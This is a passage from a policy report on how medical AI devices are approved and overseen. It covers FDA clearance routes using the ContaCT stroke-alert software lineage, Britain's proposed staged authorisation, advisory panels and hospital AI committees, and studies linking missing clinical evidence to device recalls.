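| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness of the device itself | 180 days by statute | 0.4% |

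Review days exclude time the FDA spends waiting for a manufacturer's answers. This helps explain why the median AI device cleared in 2025 took 142 days from application to decision, according to IntuitionLabs.

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries when the agency updated it on 4 September 2026, and the share of devices going through each route has hardly changed. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports a study of the 1,430 devices authorised by the end of 2025. Of these, 1,376 (96%) went through 510(k) and 54 went through the other two routes. The list is incomplete because the FDA compiles it by searching public summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms.

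### What the FDA knew about ContaCT

In 2017, the stroke-alert program ContaCT had no predicate (a similar device already legally on the market), so its maker, Viz.ai, asked the FDA for De Novo review. The FDA took 137 days, 17 more than the statute allows.

Besides the accuracy study, the FDA wanted to know whether alerts would bring in a specialist sooner. According to Innolitics's copy of the decision summary, hospital records showed when the radiologist had notified the specialist in only 85 of the 300 cases. In 44 of those, the patient had a blockage that ContaCT detected. The alert would have arrived before the radiologist's notification in 42 of the 44. In one case it would have arrived almost 13 minutes later, and in another nearly three and a half hours earlier.

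The FDA acknowledged that these 44 patients might not be typical, but judged that the average gain of 51 minutes was too large for such a bias to explain. That seems reasonable for the blockages the program detected, though there was no gain for those it missed.

The FDA cited published research in which each minute saved before treatment gave stroke patients an average of 4.2 more days of healthy life. If treatment began the full 51 minutes sooner, patients would gain about seven months on average. But patients still have to reach an operating room with a specialist, and the FDA noted that this depended on the regional healthcare system. Viz.ai had not measured whether anyone was treated sooner or recovered better.

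### The products that followed

Aidoc, an Israeli firm, was the first company to cite ContaCT. Its program BriefCase searches a different kind of CT scan for bleeding in the brain and alerts a radiologist at a desktop computer instead of a specialist on a phone. In the clearance summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *K180647*, Aidoc wrote that the two products' uses "differ slightly". The FDA cleared BriefCase in August 2018, less than six months after its decision on ContaCT.

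Eight months later, Aidoc obtained clearance for a version that finds blood clots in the lungs. It cited its own brain-bleed program as the predicate and, according to Innolitics' *BriefCase*, described the two as identical except for the images used in training. This review took 90 days. The FDA has since cleared many more programs in ContaCT's category. In January, the FDA (2026) cleared one that detects brain aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery that can burst.

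| Decision | What the program finds | Predicate | Test scans | Sensitivity | What the maker compared its alert time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Blocked brain artery | None | 300 | 87.8% | Time until the radiologist notified the specialist |
| August 2018 | Bleeding in the brain | ContaCT | 198 | 93.6% | Time until a radiologist opened the scan |
| April 2019 | Clot in the lung | Aidoc's brain-bleed program | 184 | 90.6% | Time until a radiologist opened the scan |
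| January 2026 | Brain aneurysm of 3 mm or more | Aidoc's earlier aneurysm program | 544 | 87.8% | Alert time of the earlier program |

The first three products form a direct chain. The aneurysm program is in the same category, but it may descend from ContaCT through a different chain, or may not descend from it at all.

Each maker ran a new accuracy study, and the most recent is the largest. The evidence that alerts save time has become weaker. Viz.ai's two times were comparable because both ended when a specialist was notified. Aidoc instead compared the average time to send its brain-bleed alert, 4.5 minutes, with the time radiologists normally took to open the scan, 72.6 minutes. A radiologist in the middle of another case might not respond to an alert for ten minutes, so the true gain was probably smaller than the reported 68 minutes.

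For the aneurysm program, Aidoc showed only that its new alert took 45 seconds, compared with 252 for its old one. That can't show whether doctors look at the scan sooner with the software than without it.

A second clearance in January 2026 shows how much a product can differ from its predicate. The FDA (2026) allowed Aidoc to sell a program that checks a CT scan of the body for 11 conditions, including appendicitis, a blocked bowel and a broken pelvis. The predicate checks for only one, a tear in the wall of the aorta. Aidoc argued that both programs raise the same question of whether they sort scans accurately.

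However, combining 11 checks in one program raises at least one new question, about how many false alarms they produce together. Suppose each check has a specificity of 98% and their errors are independent. One check would wrongly flag 2% of patients who have none of the conditions, while all 11 together would wrongly flag 20%. If each check's specificity were 90%, the 11 together would wrongly flag 69%. A reviewer who compared the conditions with the predicate one at a time could miss this, and radiologists may stop paying attention to a program that raises so many false alarms.

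### Drift, and the case for predicates

Other products can differ even more from their predicates. According to *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), more than a third of the AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 had an immediate predicate that did not use AI. Such a predicate may have the same purpose as the new device, but its record can't show much about how a trained model fails on patients unlike those in its training data.

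Accuracy could also decline gradually. If the FDA required each product only to come within two percentage points of its predicate's sensitivity, a line of products that started at 90% could be down to 80% after five generations. A fixed minimum prevents this. Aidoc tested both its lung-clot and its aneurysm program against a goal of 80% for sensitivity and specificity, and in both cases the whole 95% confidence interval was above it. However, 80% may not be the right goal for both a lung clot and a small aneurysm, since missing one can be much more dangerous than missing the other.

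The best defence of 510(k) is that a predicate saves reviewers from settling the same question twice. Once the FDA has decided that an alert can safely run alongside a radiologist's normal work, it can concentrate on how well the next program detects its target. Under the FDA's classification order, the maker of every successor to ContaCT must submit test results for its own device. 510(k)'s lighter requirements probably help small companies. In the study reported by AuntMinnie, 502 of the 740 companies with an authorised AI device had only one. Many might not have been able to pay for a full premarket approval.

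This defence works well for accuracy, which each maker measures again. It works less well for the benefit to patients, because later makers can rely on an argument that Viz.ai supported with 44 cases. The FDA could fix this without a new law, because the special controls already require makers to demonstrate "effective triage", for example through a shorter time until a clinician reviews the images. The FDA could insist that makers measure that time directly, with and without the software, instead of accepting the time at which an alert goes out.

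The 510(k) route also covers changes to a maker's own product. In October 2022, Viz.ai obtained another clearance for ContaCT, which it had renamed Viz LVO. The clearance took 22 days because the company used a faster procedure for modified devices, according to 510k Database's *K223042 Viz LVO ContaCT*. At about the same time, a rival's stroke program, Rapid NCCT Stroke, took 161 days under the ordinary procedure.

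### Guidance and staffing at the FDA

The FDA's special controls are law, but most of its advice on AI is in guidance, which makers may depart from if they meet the legal requirements another way. In December 2024 the agency completed its guidance on plans that let makers get future changes approved in advance. In January 2025 it issued a broader draft on AI devices, covering everything from design to monitoring after sale. IntuitionLabs still described it as a draft in October 2026. Until the FDA finishes it, a company with a new kind of product has to use earlier decisions and meetings with the agency to work out much of what reviewers want.

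The FDA's capacity has been in doubt since March 2025, when the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the agency. The department said the cuts would not affect device reviewers. But reviewers depend on colleagues who write guidance, run computer systems and advise on statistics, so the cuts could still affect reviews.

The FDA's output has not fallen. By IntuitionLabs' count of the September 2026 list, the agency authorised 235 AI devices in 2024, 335 in 2025 (a rise of 43%) and 181 in the first half of 2026. These figures are reassuring about delays, but they don't measure how carefully reviewers read the applications. If fewer people were handling more files, they might first stop asking the extra question about a missing patient group, and a count of clearances would not show that.

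Under Commissioner Marty Makary, the FDA also introduced AI tools for its own staff. The tools are intended to shorten scientific review, according to *FDA's list of authorized AI-powered medical devices quietly grows* in Becker's Hospital Review. They could free reviewers from routine reading, but they will be less useful if reviewers rely on a summary of the maker's submission and stop looking for what the maker left out.

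### Generative AI

The FDA has no separate route for generative AI (models that produce new text or images). In a paper for its digital health advisory committee, the FDA wrote that it approaches such devices in much the same way as other AI devices. It also said it would look for ways to label the devices on its list that contain large language models or other foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. According to IntuitionLabs, researchers who reviewed 1,016 authorisations up to December 2024 found no language models among them.

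Aidoc's program for 11 conditions is built on a foundation model, but a tester can still count its errors in the same way as for ContaCT. The model is locked, so it doesn't change in use, and for each condition it either raises a flag or does not.

A program that writes a radiologist's report is much harder to assess. It might correctly describe a tumour but put it in the wrong lung, or leave out a fracture while getting everything else right. Before anyone can calculate an error rate, they have to decide what counts as an error and how serious each kind is. Two experts may also write different reports that are both acceptable.

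A program that comments on anything visible in a scan also could not use a program that flags a single disease as its predicate, because the two have different intended uses. The first such product would therefore probably need De Novo review or premarket approval. If the FDA chose De Novo, its special controls for that product would set the tests for all its successors, so it would be worth taking longer than 150 days to get them right.

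### Britain's plan for staged approval

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plays a smaller part in approving individual devices than the FDA does. Private organisations called approved bodies assess most of the riskier devices before sale, much as notified bodies do in the EU, and makers of class I devices generally assess their own. The MHRA supervises the system and can act against unsafe products.

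In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent group of experts, to advise on new rules. The group gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its non-binding recommendations on 10 September 2026. It said that a response from across government would follow (National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, 2026).

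The Commission's main criticism was that the current rules suit products that don't change and can be assessed once. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations*, 73% of respondents to the Commission's call for evidence thought the rules were not enough to ensure safety and performance, and 61% thought the requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient. People who answer such a call tend to have strong views, so these figures are a poor guide to general opinion.

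The most important proposal is to authorise new AI models in stages. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this with the L-plates that learner drivers in Britain must display. A new model would first go to a limited number of hospitals, under close supervision and with extra safeguards. If it performed safely there, the maker could use the results to apply for full authorisation.

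For a stroke program, this could produce better evidence than a study of stored scans. Suppose five hospitals each treat 100 patients with a blocked brain artery every year. If the program detected 450 of the 500 blockages in its first year, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be about 87% to 92%. The hospitals could also record how soon a specialist responded and how soon treatment began, which Viz.ai's study could not record. They would have to compare the program's output with a radiologist's reading of every scan, including those without an alert, to find the strokes it missed.

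The comparison with learner drivers does not fit every program. A radiologist who reads every scan can correct a stroke program, much as an instructor can brake, but nobody can do this when a chatbot advises a patient at home. The Commission also wants to start with hospitals that can show they are ready for AI, and a program that does well with their trained staff and modern scanners may do worse elsewhere. Including a few ordinary hospitals before full authorisation would help. It would also help to decide at the start which results would end the trial, because a hospital that has reorganised its work around a program will be reluctant to give it up.

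The Commission also recommended wider use of regulatory sandboxes, where companies and officials can try out products and rules under supervision. The MHRA already has one for medical AI, the AI Airlock, which it uses to investigate regulatory problems. A sandbox helps a regulator work out what evidence to ask for. Staged authorisation would go further by giving products a route to market.

HTN reports that the Commission found makers have themselves declared many AI products to be class I, which leaves the risks and benefits to patients poorly understood. Some of these products may need outside checks before use. The Commission also wants the MHRA to be able to approve planned changes in advance and fine companies that break the rules. It wants makers to report on performance more regularly, and the public to be able to look up safety problems with a particular device.

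Better supervision of devices won't cover everything that hospitals use. The MHRA recently confirmed that software intended only to transcribe consultations, summarise them or draft letters for a clinician to check is not a medical device under the current rules. If such a program leaves a drug allergy out of a summary and the doctor doesn't notice, the patient could be badly hurt. The Commission recommended updating the definition of a medical device to clarify when AI products qualify, which could change which products are regulated as devices.

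Most of these plans also depend on hospitals. The Commission proposed contracts that set out how the maker and the hospital must each control risks, so that front-line staff are not left with all the work after a program is installed. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, which supported the Commission's research, told the MHRA that the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed. For example, a hospital that agrees to check for missed strokes needs a radiologist with time to do it.

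## Expert panels and hospital committees

To judge a therapy chatbot, a regulator would need people such as a psychiatrist, a statistician, an engineer who understands language models and someone who has lived with depression, but few regulators employ them all. A review panel brings together people from several disciplines to examine a system and advise or decide on its use. Panels that serve regulators usually only advise. A hospital committee can have more power because it may be able to refuse a product that the regulator has already cleared.

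### The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee

The FDA's panel for software and AI is the Digital Health Advisory Committee. According to the FDA, the commissioner or a delegate chooses its nine voting members for their knowledge of digital health. Temporary members join for particular topics. The committee meets in public, and outsiders can speak. By 30 June 2026 it had met twice and had not voted on a product at either meeting.

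The first meeting, on 20 and 21 November 2024, was about generative AI. The FDA had authorised 950 AI devices by then, none of them generative, so its advisers discussed general questions. The FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024) describe a talk by Nina Kottler of the company Radiology Partners about AI that drafts the conclusions of radiology reports. Experts reviewed 3,000 reports and found that 4.8% of the drafts contained an error that could affect the patient's care. After radiologists edited the drafts, the rate fell to either 1% or 0.5%, as the minutes give both figures. Editing evidently catches most of the errors, though radiologists may check less carefully once they are used to drafts that are nearly always right.

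The committee then listed what makers should tell the FDA, according to the agency's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024). The list includes whether a person checks the output, which foundation model the device uses and how that model is known to fail. Members also wanted makers to measure how much the answers vary, how often the device invents things and how serious its errors are. They thought a plan for monitoring after sale was especially important when the maker knows little about the foundation model. The list is useful, but the committee did not say how many errors of each kind would be too many.

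At the second meeting, on 6 November 2025, the FDA described a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats adults with major depression who are not in therapy. The agency then asked what would change if the maker sold the chatbot without a prescription, let it diagnose people by itself, extended it to other conditions or offered it to children.

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that members saw a real benefit for patients who can't get a therapist. They wanted a clinician to examine each patient before prescribing the device and to agree a plan in case symptoms got worse. They also suggested a one-tap button for reaching human help. They were more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. For children, they called for large, well-controlled trials and versions designed for each age group.

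The committee also doubted that makers should compare their chatbot with a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so almost any attention could look effective by comparison. Members thought an autonomous device might have to perform as well as one with human involvement, which is a much harder test than beating a waiting list.

The committee heard 16 public presentations, and the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) shows wide disagreement among the speakers. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot, argued that existing rules already deal with the main risks of these products. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research replied, in effect, that wellness can't be cleanly separated from treatment, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. She wanted randomised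 trials and doubted that patients who avoid therapy would heed a warning label.

### What the FDA did with the advice

On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments. According to a note by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA proposes grading risk by how far the software acts by itself, from giving information to taking action, and by how much harm would follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. The FDA also suggests that developers of foundation models could voluntarily file information about them, which device makers could then cite with permission.

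Both ideas fit the committee's advice, but it is hard to say how much the advice mattered, because the FDA already matched its demands to risk before it asked the committee. The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for thorough monitoring afterwards, which some speakers at the meetings had opposed. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen had told the committee that the FDA too often approves products first and looks for problems later.

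The paper is not guidance, and Covington points out that it doesn't say how much evidence each level of risk would require and that formal policy could be months or years away. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. Two years after the first meeting, a company with a therapy chatbot knew what experts thought it should measure, but it didn't know what result would be good enough.

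### How often the FDA follows its committees

The FDA doesn't have to follow its advisers, but says in its meeting notice *November 6, 2025* (2025) that it generally does. The best figures are for drug committees. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 of their meetings from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's action matched 262 of the 298 votes the researchers could compare, or 88%.

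When the FDA departed from its committees' advice, it was mostly to approve drugs they had opposed. By November 2022, it had approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that a committee supported and 20 of the 60 that a committee opposed. The approvals after a negative vote may have rested on new evidence, because the median one came 700 days after the vote. One year after the vote, the FDA had approved only 8 of the 66 drugs with a negative vote. But it seldom asked the committee to review the new evidence.

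The FDA's decisions on new drugs matched 88% of the committees' votes. If the FDA had approved the same share of drugs without regard to the votes, it would have matched about 62% of them by chance. But the committees may sometimes have predicted a decision that the FDA was going to make anyway, and Daval and colleagues add that the FDA might also arrange a committee to favour the result it wants.

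The FDA went against 3 of 7 advisory committee votes in 2025, compared with 16% between 2020 and 2024, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies cited in *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026). This record is worse, but it rests on few cases. If the true rate were still 16%, the FDA would go against three or more of seven votes about 9% of the time.

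The fall in the number of FDA advisory meetings is better established. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Across the whole agency, there were 38 meetings in 2024 and 14 in 2025 (Lawrence, 2026, *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*). In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, the head of the FDA's drug centre, said of panels on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed" (KFF Health News, *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*). Tidmarsh left in October, and votes on individual products resumed in 2026. In one week in July, a committee voted 9–3 against a cell therapy for muscular dystrophy and 10–3 for a melanoma drug (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*).

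Officials have practical objections to committees. One told reporters that they are costly and slow, and that members "do not do their homework". Preparation is also expensive for companies. Sydnexis, which was developing an eye treatment, told Lawrence that it had spent millions preparing for a meeting that the FDA then called off. But an advisory meeting makes the FDA and the company argue from their data in public, so outsiders can check the decision more easily than one made in private.

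FDA panels rarely review individual AI devices. The agency may convene a device panel before it approves a novel class III device, but hardly any AI devices take the premarket approval route. Stroke software submitted through 510(k), for example, would not normally go before a panel. The Digital Health Advisory Committee can therefore influence AI devices mainly through general advice.

### Expert panels in Europe

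Most AI software never reaches the EU's expert panels. Under Article 54 of the Medical Device Regulation, a notified body must consult a panel before certifying most new class III implants, and class IIb devices that use power to deliver medicines or remove them from the body. The European Commission appoints the experts, and the European Medicines Agency runs the panels' secretariat.

The panel reads the notified body's report on the maker's clinical evidence. It has 21 days to decide whether to give an opinion, based on factors such as how novel the device is and whether serious incidents caused by similar devices have increased. If it decides to give one, it must do so within 60 days of receiving the file. The notified body may issue the certificate against the panel's advice, but it must justify doing so.

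A stroke-alert program is neither an implant nor a drug pump, so no expert panel would review it, even if the notified body put it in class III. Limiting review to those devices made sense when the riskiest devices were physical, but it is harder to defend for software that could cause a death by missing a diagnosis. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would give the panels more tasks, including advising on which devices count as "breakthrough" and should reach the market faster. That could bring some AI software before a panel, though more for its novelty and usefulness than for its risk.

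The AI Act has a separate scientific panel of independent experts who advise the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The panel can also alert the Office to a model that may pose risks across the EU. It does not review medical devices, but its work could help a notified body assess a device built on one of those models.

### Hospital AI committees

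A regulator decides whether a company may sell a program, and a hospital then decides whether to use it. Many American hospitals give this job to a committee of doctors, nurses, data scientists, security staff and lawyers. The committee can ask questions that a regulator rarely asks, such as whether the hospital has the problem the program solves, who will answer the alerts at night, and what result would make the hospital switch it off.

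A hospital can be right to drop an AI tool even if the tool is still accurate. The FDA's 2024 minutes give a good example. Early in the pandemic, UC San Diego's hospitals used an AI tool to look for signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and at first it influenced about 20% of clinical decisions. As testing for the virus improved, the tool was no longer needed, and the hospitals dropped it in 2020.

Local testing also finds faults that a national study can't. Keith Dreyer of the hospital group Mass General Brigham told the FDA's committee that a change in scanner settings can make a program perform worse. The hospital then has to restore the old settings or stop using the program for that purpose. Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego wanted hospitals to share formal responsibility for testing and monitoring.

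In a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals. About 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61% said they had checked accuracy on their own patients, and 44% said they had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to test. The survey relied on hospitals' own answers, so it doesn't show how good the tests were.

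Small hospitals lack both the staff to monitor an AI program and enough patients to judge it. If only 20 of a hospital's patients have a blocked brain artery in a year, the hospital's committee can't tell from their results whether the program is excellent or poor. Thomas Maddox, a member of the FDA's committee, warned that heavy monitoring duties could also leave small and rural hospitals without any AI. Pooling results in a shared registry would help with both problems, though it could hide a fault that affects only one hospital.

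In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes hospitals and technology companies. They ask hospitals to put someone in charge of AI, protect patients' data, check for bias, monitor performance, train staff and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance gives a committee a sensible agenda, but a hospital could adopt every policy in it without properly measuring the accuracy of any AI program.

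### Independent assurance laboratories

CHAI has also promoted a national network of assurance laboratories, which would test products on data the makers had not seen. A small hospital could then read a laboratory's report instead of running a study it can't afford. At the FDA's 2025 meeting, Miguel Amador of the company Complear Health asked for shared testing facilities, and two speakers from MIT wanted makers to open an interface through which outsiders could test a chatbot with simulated patients in crisis.

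The main political objection concerns who would run the laboratories. CHAI's members include large technology companies and hospital systems, some of which develop AI themselves. In 2024 Republican members of Congress warned that such firms could judge their smaller competitors. A laboratory paid by the maker would also have the same conflict of interest as the notified bodies. The remedies tested in Gujarat, such as central payment and random assignment, would suit such a laboratory well.

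The scientific objection to laboratory testing is that a program's accuracy depends on where it runs. A laboratory in Boston can't establish how a program performs with an old scanner in rural Montana. This justifies keeping some local testing, but it is a weak argument against having laboratories at all. A laboratory could use a hidden set of several hundred scans to identify programs that perform poorly everywhere, and hospitals could then concentrate their local checks on what is unusual about their own site.

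### What makes a panel's judgement better

The basic argument for a panel is that a majority of experts can be right more often than any one of them. Suppose that nine experts each have a 70% chance of judging a device correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If eight of them follow the first to speak, the panel will be right 70% of the time, which is no better than a single expert.

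FDA committees used to vote in turn, so later members knew how earlier ones had voted. Newham and Midjord estimated in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* that around half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. About 9% of the votes cast in turn actually went against the member's own assessment for this reason.

In 2007 the FDA began requiring advisory committee members to vote at the same time. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares meetings before and after the change, using 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%. Discussions covered a wider range of subjects, members directed more of their questions to each other, and speaking time was more equal. Most of the fall in unanimity was associated with this broader discussion. A plausible reason is that members who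 could no longer see a colleague's vote before casting their own had to ask what the colleague thought.

Drugs that committees recommended under the new rule were also less likely to be withdrawn later or to receive the FDA's most serious warning. This is encouraging evidence that the rule improved decisions, but other changes in how the FDA handled drug safety between the two periods could explain part of the difference.

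Voting simultaneously doesn't remove every influence on panel members. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* found that on the FDA's panel for heart devices, where the seating plan set the speaking order, members who spoke later were more often in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. Simple herding would predict the opposite, since late speakers would join the majority. Whatever the reason, patient safety shouldn't depend on where panel members sit.

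Members could each write down a score and their reasons before anyone speaks. The chair could then open the discussion with the points on which they differ most, and members could score again afterwards. None of these studies tested this procedure, but it takes little time or money, and a hospital committee could adopt it almost immediately.

### Missing experts and missing information

Independent votes are of limited use if everybody on the panel has the same training. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) covers 49 meetings of 11 device panels from 2011 to 2016. The majority favoured approval in 43 of them. Physicians held 75% of the voting seats and biostatisticians 12%. The remaining experts, such as engineers and epidemiologists, had more than twice the physicians' odds of voting against approval.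 A panel of doctors alone would probably have heard fewer objections, although the study doesn't prove that the objectors were right.

Temporary members often supply the missing expertise. They made up half the members at 88 drug meetings that *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* examined. But the system is fragile. An insider told McKenzie that a cancer committee's meeting in May 2025 was chaotic, partly because a hiring freeze kept out specialists in the diseases under discussion. Three officials told Lawrence that the White House must now approve new committee members, which career staff used to handle. If political loyalty affects those choices, the members' errors will be less independent however they vote.

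A panel's judgement depends on the evidence it receives. In *US FDA Advisory Panel Members' Assessment of Premarket Approval Process*, Alam, Shi and colleagues (2024) report a 2017 survey of 64 device panel members. About a third said information on serious adverse events was too superficial, and 42% said the same about long-term results. Only 46% thought the main trials were frequently well designed. Nearly nine in ten wanted the FDA to ask for their advice on trial design, which would be more useful than criticism after the company has finished the trial.

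Most of them, 52 of 58, also thought a private session before the vote could help, mainly because members would speak more clearly and honestly. That may be true, but American law on advisory committees would probably forbid such a session, and the public would not see the most important part of the discussion. Written scores could encourage some of the same candour while keeping the discussion public.

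### Conflicts of interest and patients

The people who know most about a new technology often work with the companies that make it. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) notes that links to industry may go together with expertise, so banning them could exclude some of a panel's best members. Earlier research that Maisel-Campbell and colleagues cite found only a weak association between financial ties and votes for approval. Deciding whether to allow such ties may be harder for AI than for drugs, because a few companies build the foundation models that many devices use.

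The FDA issued no conflict-of-interest waivers for the second day of the 2024 meeting, so it could evidently fill a panel on generative AI without them. BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* reported that in April 2025 Commissioner Makary moved to take drug company employees off the committees, although they could still attend. On device panels, at least, industry representatives already had no vote. A panel can also keep an expert with a conflict as a witness, who answers questions and leaves before the members decide.

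Patients have usually been witnesses too, and haven't had much influence in that role. In Alam and colleagues' survey, 83% of panel members rated the written information they read before a meeting as very or extremely influential, compared with 17% for public comments. Some suspected that companies had chosen the speakers. That is a fair worry about a witness who appears for five minutes, but less of one about a panel member who has declared any interests and read the same papers as everyone else.

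Grace Cordovano, a patient advocate, asked the FDA's committee in 2024 to treat patients as partners throughout a product's life and to give them a way to report AI errors. There is little direct evidence that patient members make a panel's decisions more accurate, but they can notice when a safeguard depends on behaviour that the other members have only imagined. Someone who has been suicidal may have a better idea than a statistician of whether a suicidal person would press the therapy chatbot's button for human help.

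## How approved medical AI has performed

A program can pass review by a regulator, an auditor and a hospital committee and still perform badly once doctors rely on it. Most of the evidence on how often this happens is American. Researchers have used the FDA's list of AI devices and its public summaries to count the studies behind those devices, and have checked its records to see which devices makers later recalled.

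### Evidence at approval

In *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) summarise their 2021 study of 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. According to the public summaries, the makers of 126 devices had tested them only retrospectively, on data collected beforehand. None of the 54 devices they rated high-risk had a prospective study, which collects data while the device is in use. Such a study can reveal misuse, such as doctors relying on a support tool to make the diagnosis. The summaries of 59 devices gave no sample size. Among the rest, the median was 300, the same as in ContaCT's study. Only 17 devices had results for groups such as women or Black patients.

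Only 37 of the summaries reported testing at more than one site. To see how much this could matter, Wu and colleagues trained three versions of a model that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays, each with data from a different hospital. All three were substantially less accurate on patients from other hospitals. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to one without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On patients in Boston, the AUC gap between white and Black patients was 0.024 for the model trained there, and 0.043 and 0.109 for the other two. These were research models, so the experiment shows how single-site testing can mislead, but not how often it has done so for products on sale.

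Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined all 903 devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. They found a clinical study reported in the summaries of 505 devices, a statement that there was none in 218, and neither in 180. Only 41 of the studies were prospective without randomisation, and 12 were randomised. The true numbers could be higher, because the summaries did not describe the design of another 259 studies. Results by sex were available for 145 devices (16%) and by age for 117 (13%), hardly better than the 13% with any subgroup results in Wu and colleagues' earlier, smaller sample.

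*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found information on test sites for only 127 of 691 devices. The median for those 127 was four sites.

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. The main measure was accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit in 28 of these trials, and an outcome that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or quality of life, in three. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials.

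The title overstates what the method can show. The researchers found registered trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they could have missed a university's trial of a product already on sale. Windecker and colleagues counted 53 prospective or randomised studies among fewer devices, which suggests that the number found depends heavily on where researchers look. The FDA also sees evidence that it doesn't publish. But hospitals have to choose devices using the public record, which for most devices doesn't show whether patients do better.

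### Recalls and missing studies

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used the FDA's recall records for 950 devices to test whether devices without clinical studies run into trouble more often, as they should if thin evidence lets bad products through. A recall can be a withdrawal from sale or a correction, such as a software fix. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) a total of 182 times. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

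Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Lee and colleagues adjusted for medical specialty, year of clearance and whether the maker was publicly traded, but not for whether the product included hardware. A scanner with built-in AI might reach the market without a clinical study, and its maker might later recall it because a part overheats. That recall would add to the association even though the missing study did not cause it.

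Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did take hardware into account in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They followed the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. By August 2024, makers had recalled 43 of the devices.

| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
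| Summary doesn't say | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

In these raw figures, devices without a study had three times the recall rate of those with one. The link was much weaker after Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and about 30 other factors. Devices whose summaries didn't mention a study then had 1.39 times the recall risk of those with a study. The 95% interval was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no link. Devices that combined software with hardware had 4.45 times the recall risk of software-only devices (1.92 to 10.66).

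The paper's abstract still presents missing studies as a cause for concern because the researchers counted any factor with at least an 80% probability of raising the risk, a looser standard than most medical research uses. They had only 43 recalled devices, almost certainly too few to settle the question. Together, the two studies make it plausible that clinical testing prevents some recalls, but Lee and colleagues' figure of 2.8 is probably too high.

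*Benefit-Risk Reporting* gives a recall rate of 5.8% for AI devices, lower than for devices without AI. The lower rate may not mean that AI devices have fewer faults, because a maker recalls a product only after somebody notices a fault, and faults in AI are unusually easy to miss.

### Why so few errors reach the databases

The FDA collects reports of injuries and malfunctions in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report certain events, while doctors and patients can choose to. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* explains that the database can't show how common a problem is, because many events go unreported and some descriptions are incomplete or wrong. The database also doesn't record how often hospitals use each device, so ten reports could come from a hundred uses or a million.

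Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices that makers issued in 18 European countries. They found no reports or notices for 826 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 that makers had recalled. The search may have missed reports that named the device differently, but anyone relying on these sources would apparently have had no warning about roughly half of the recalled devices.

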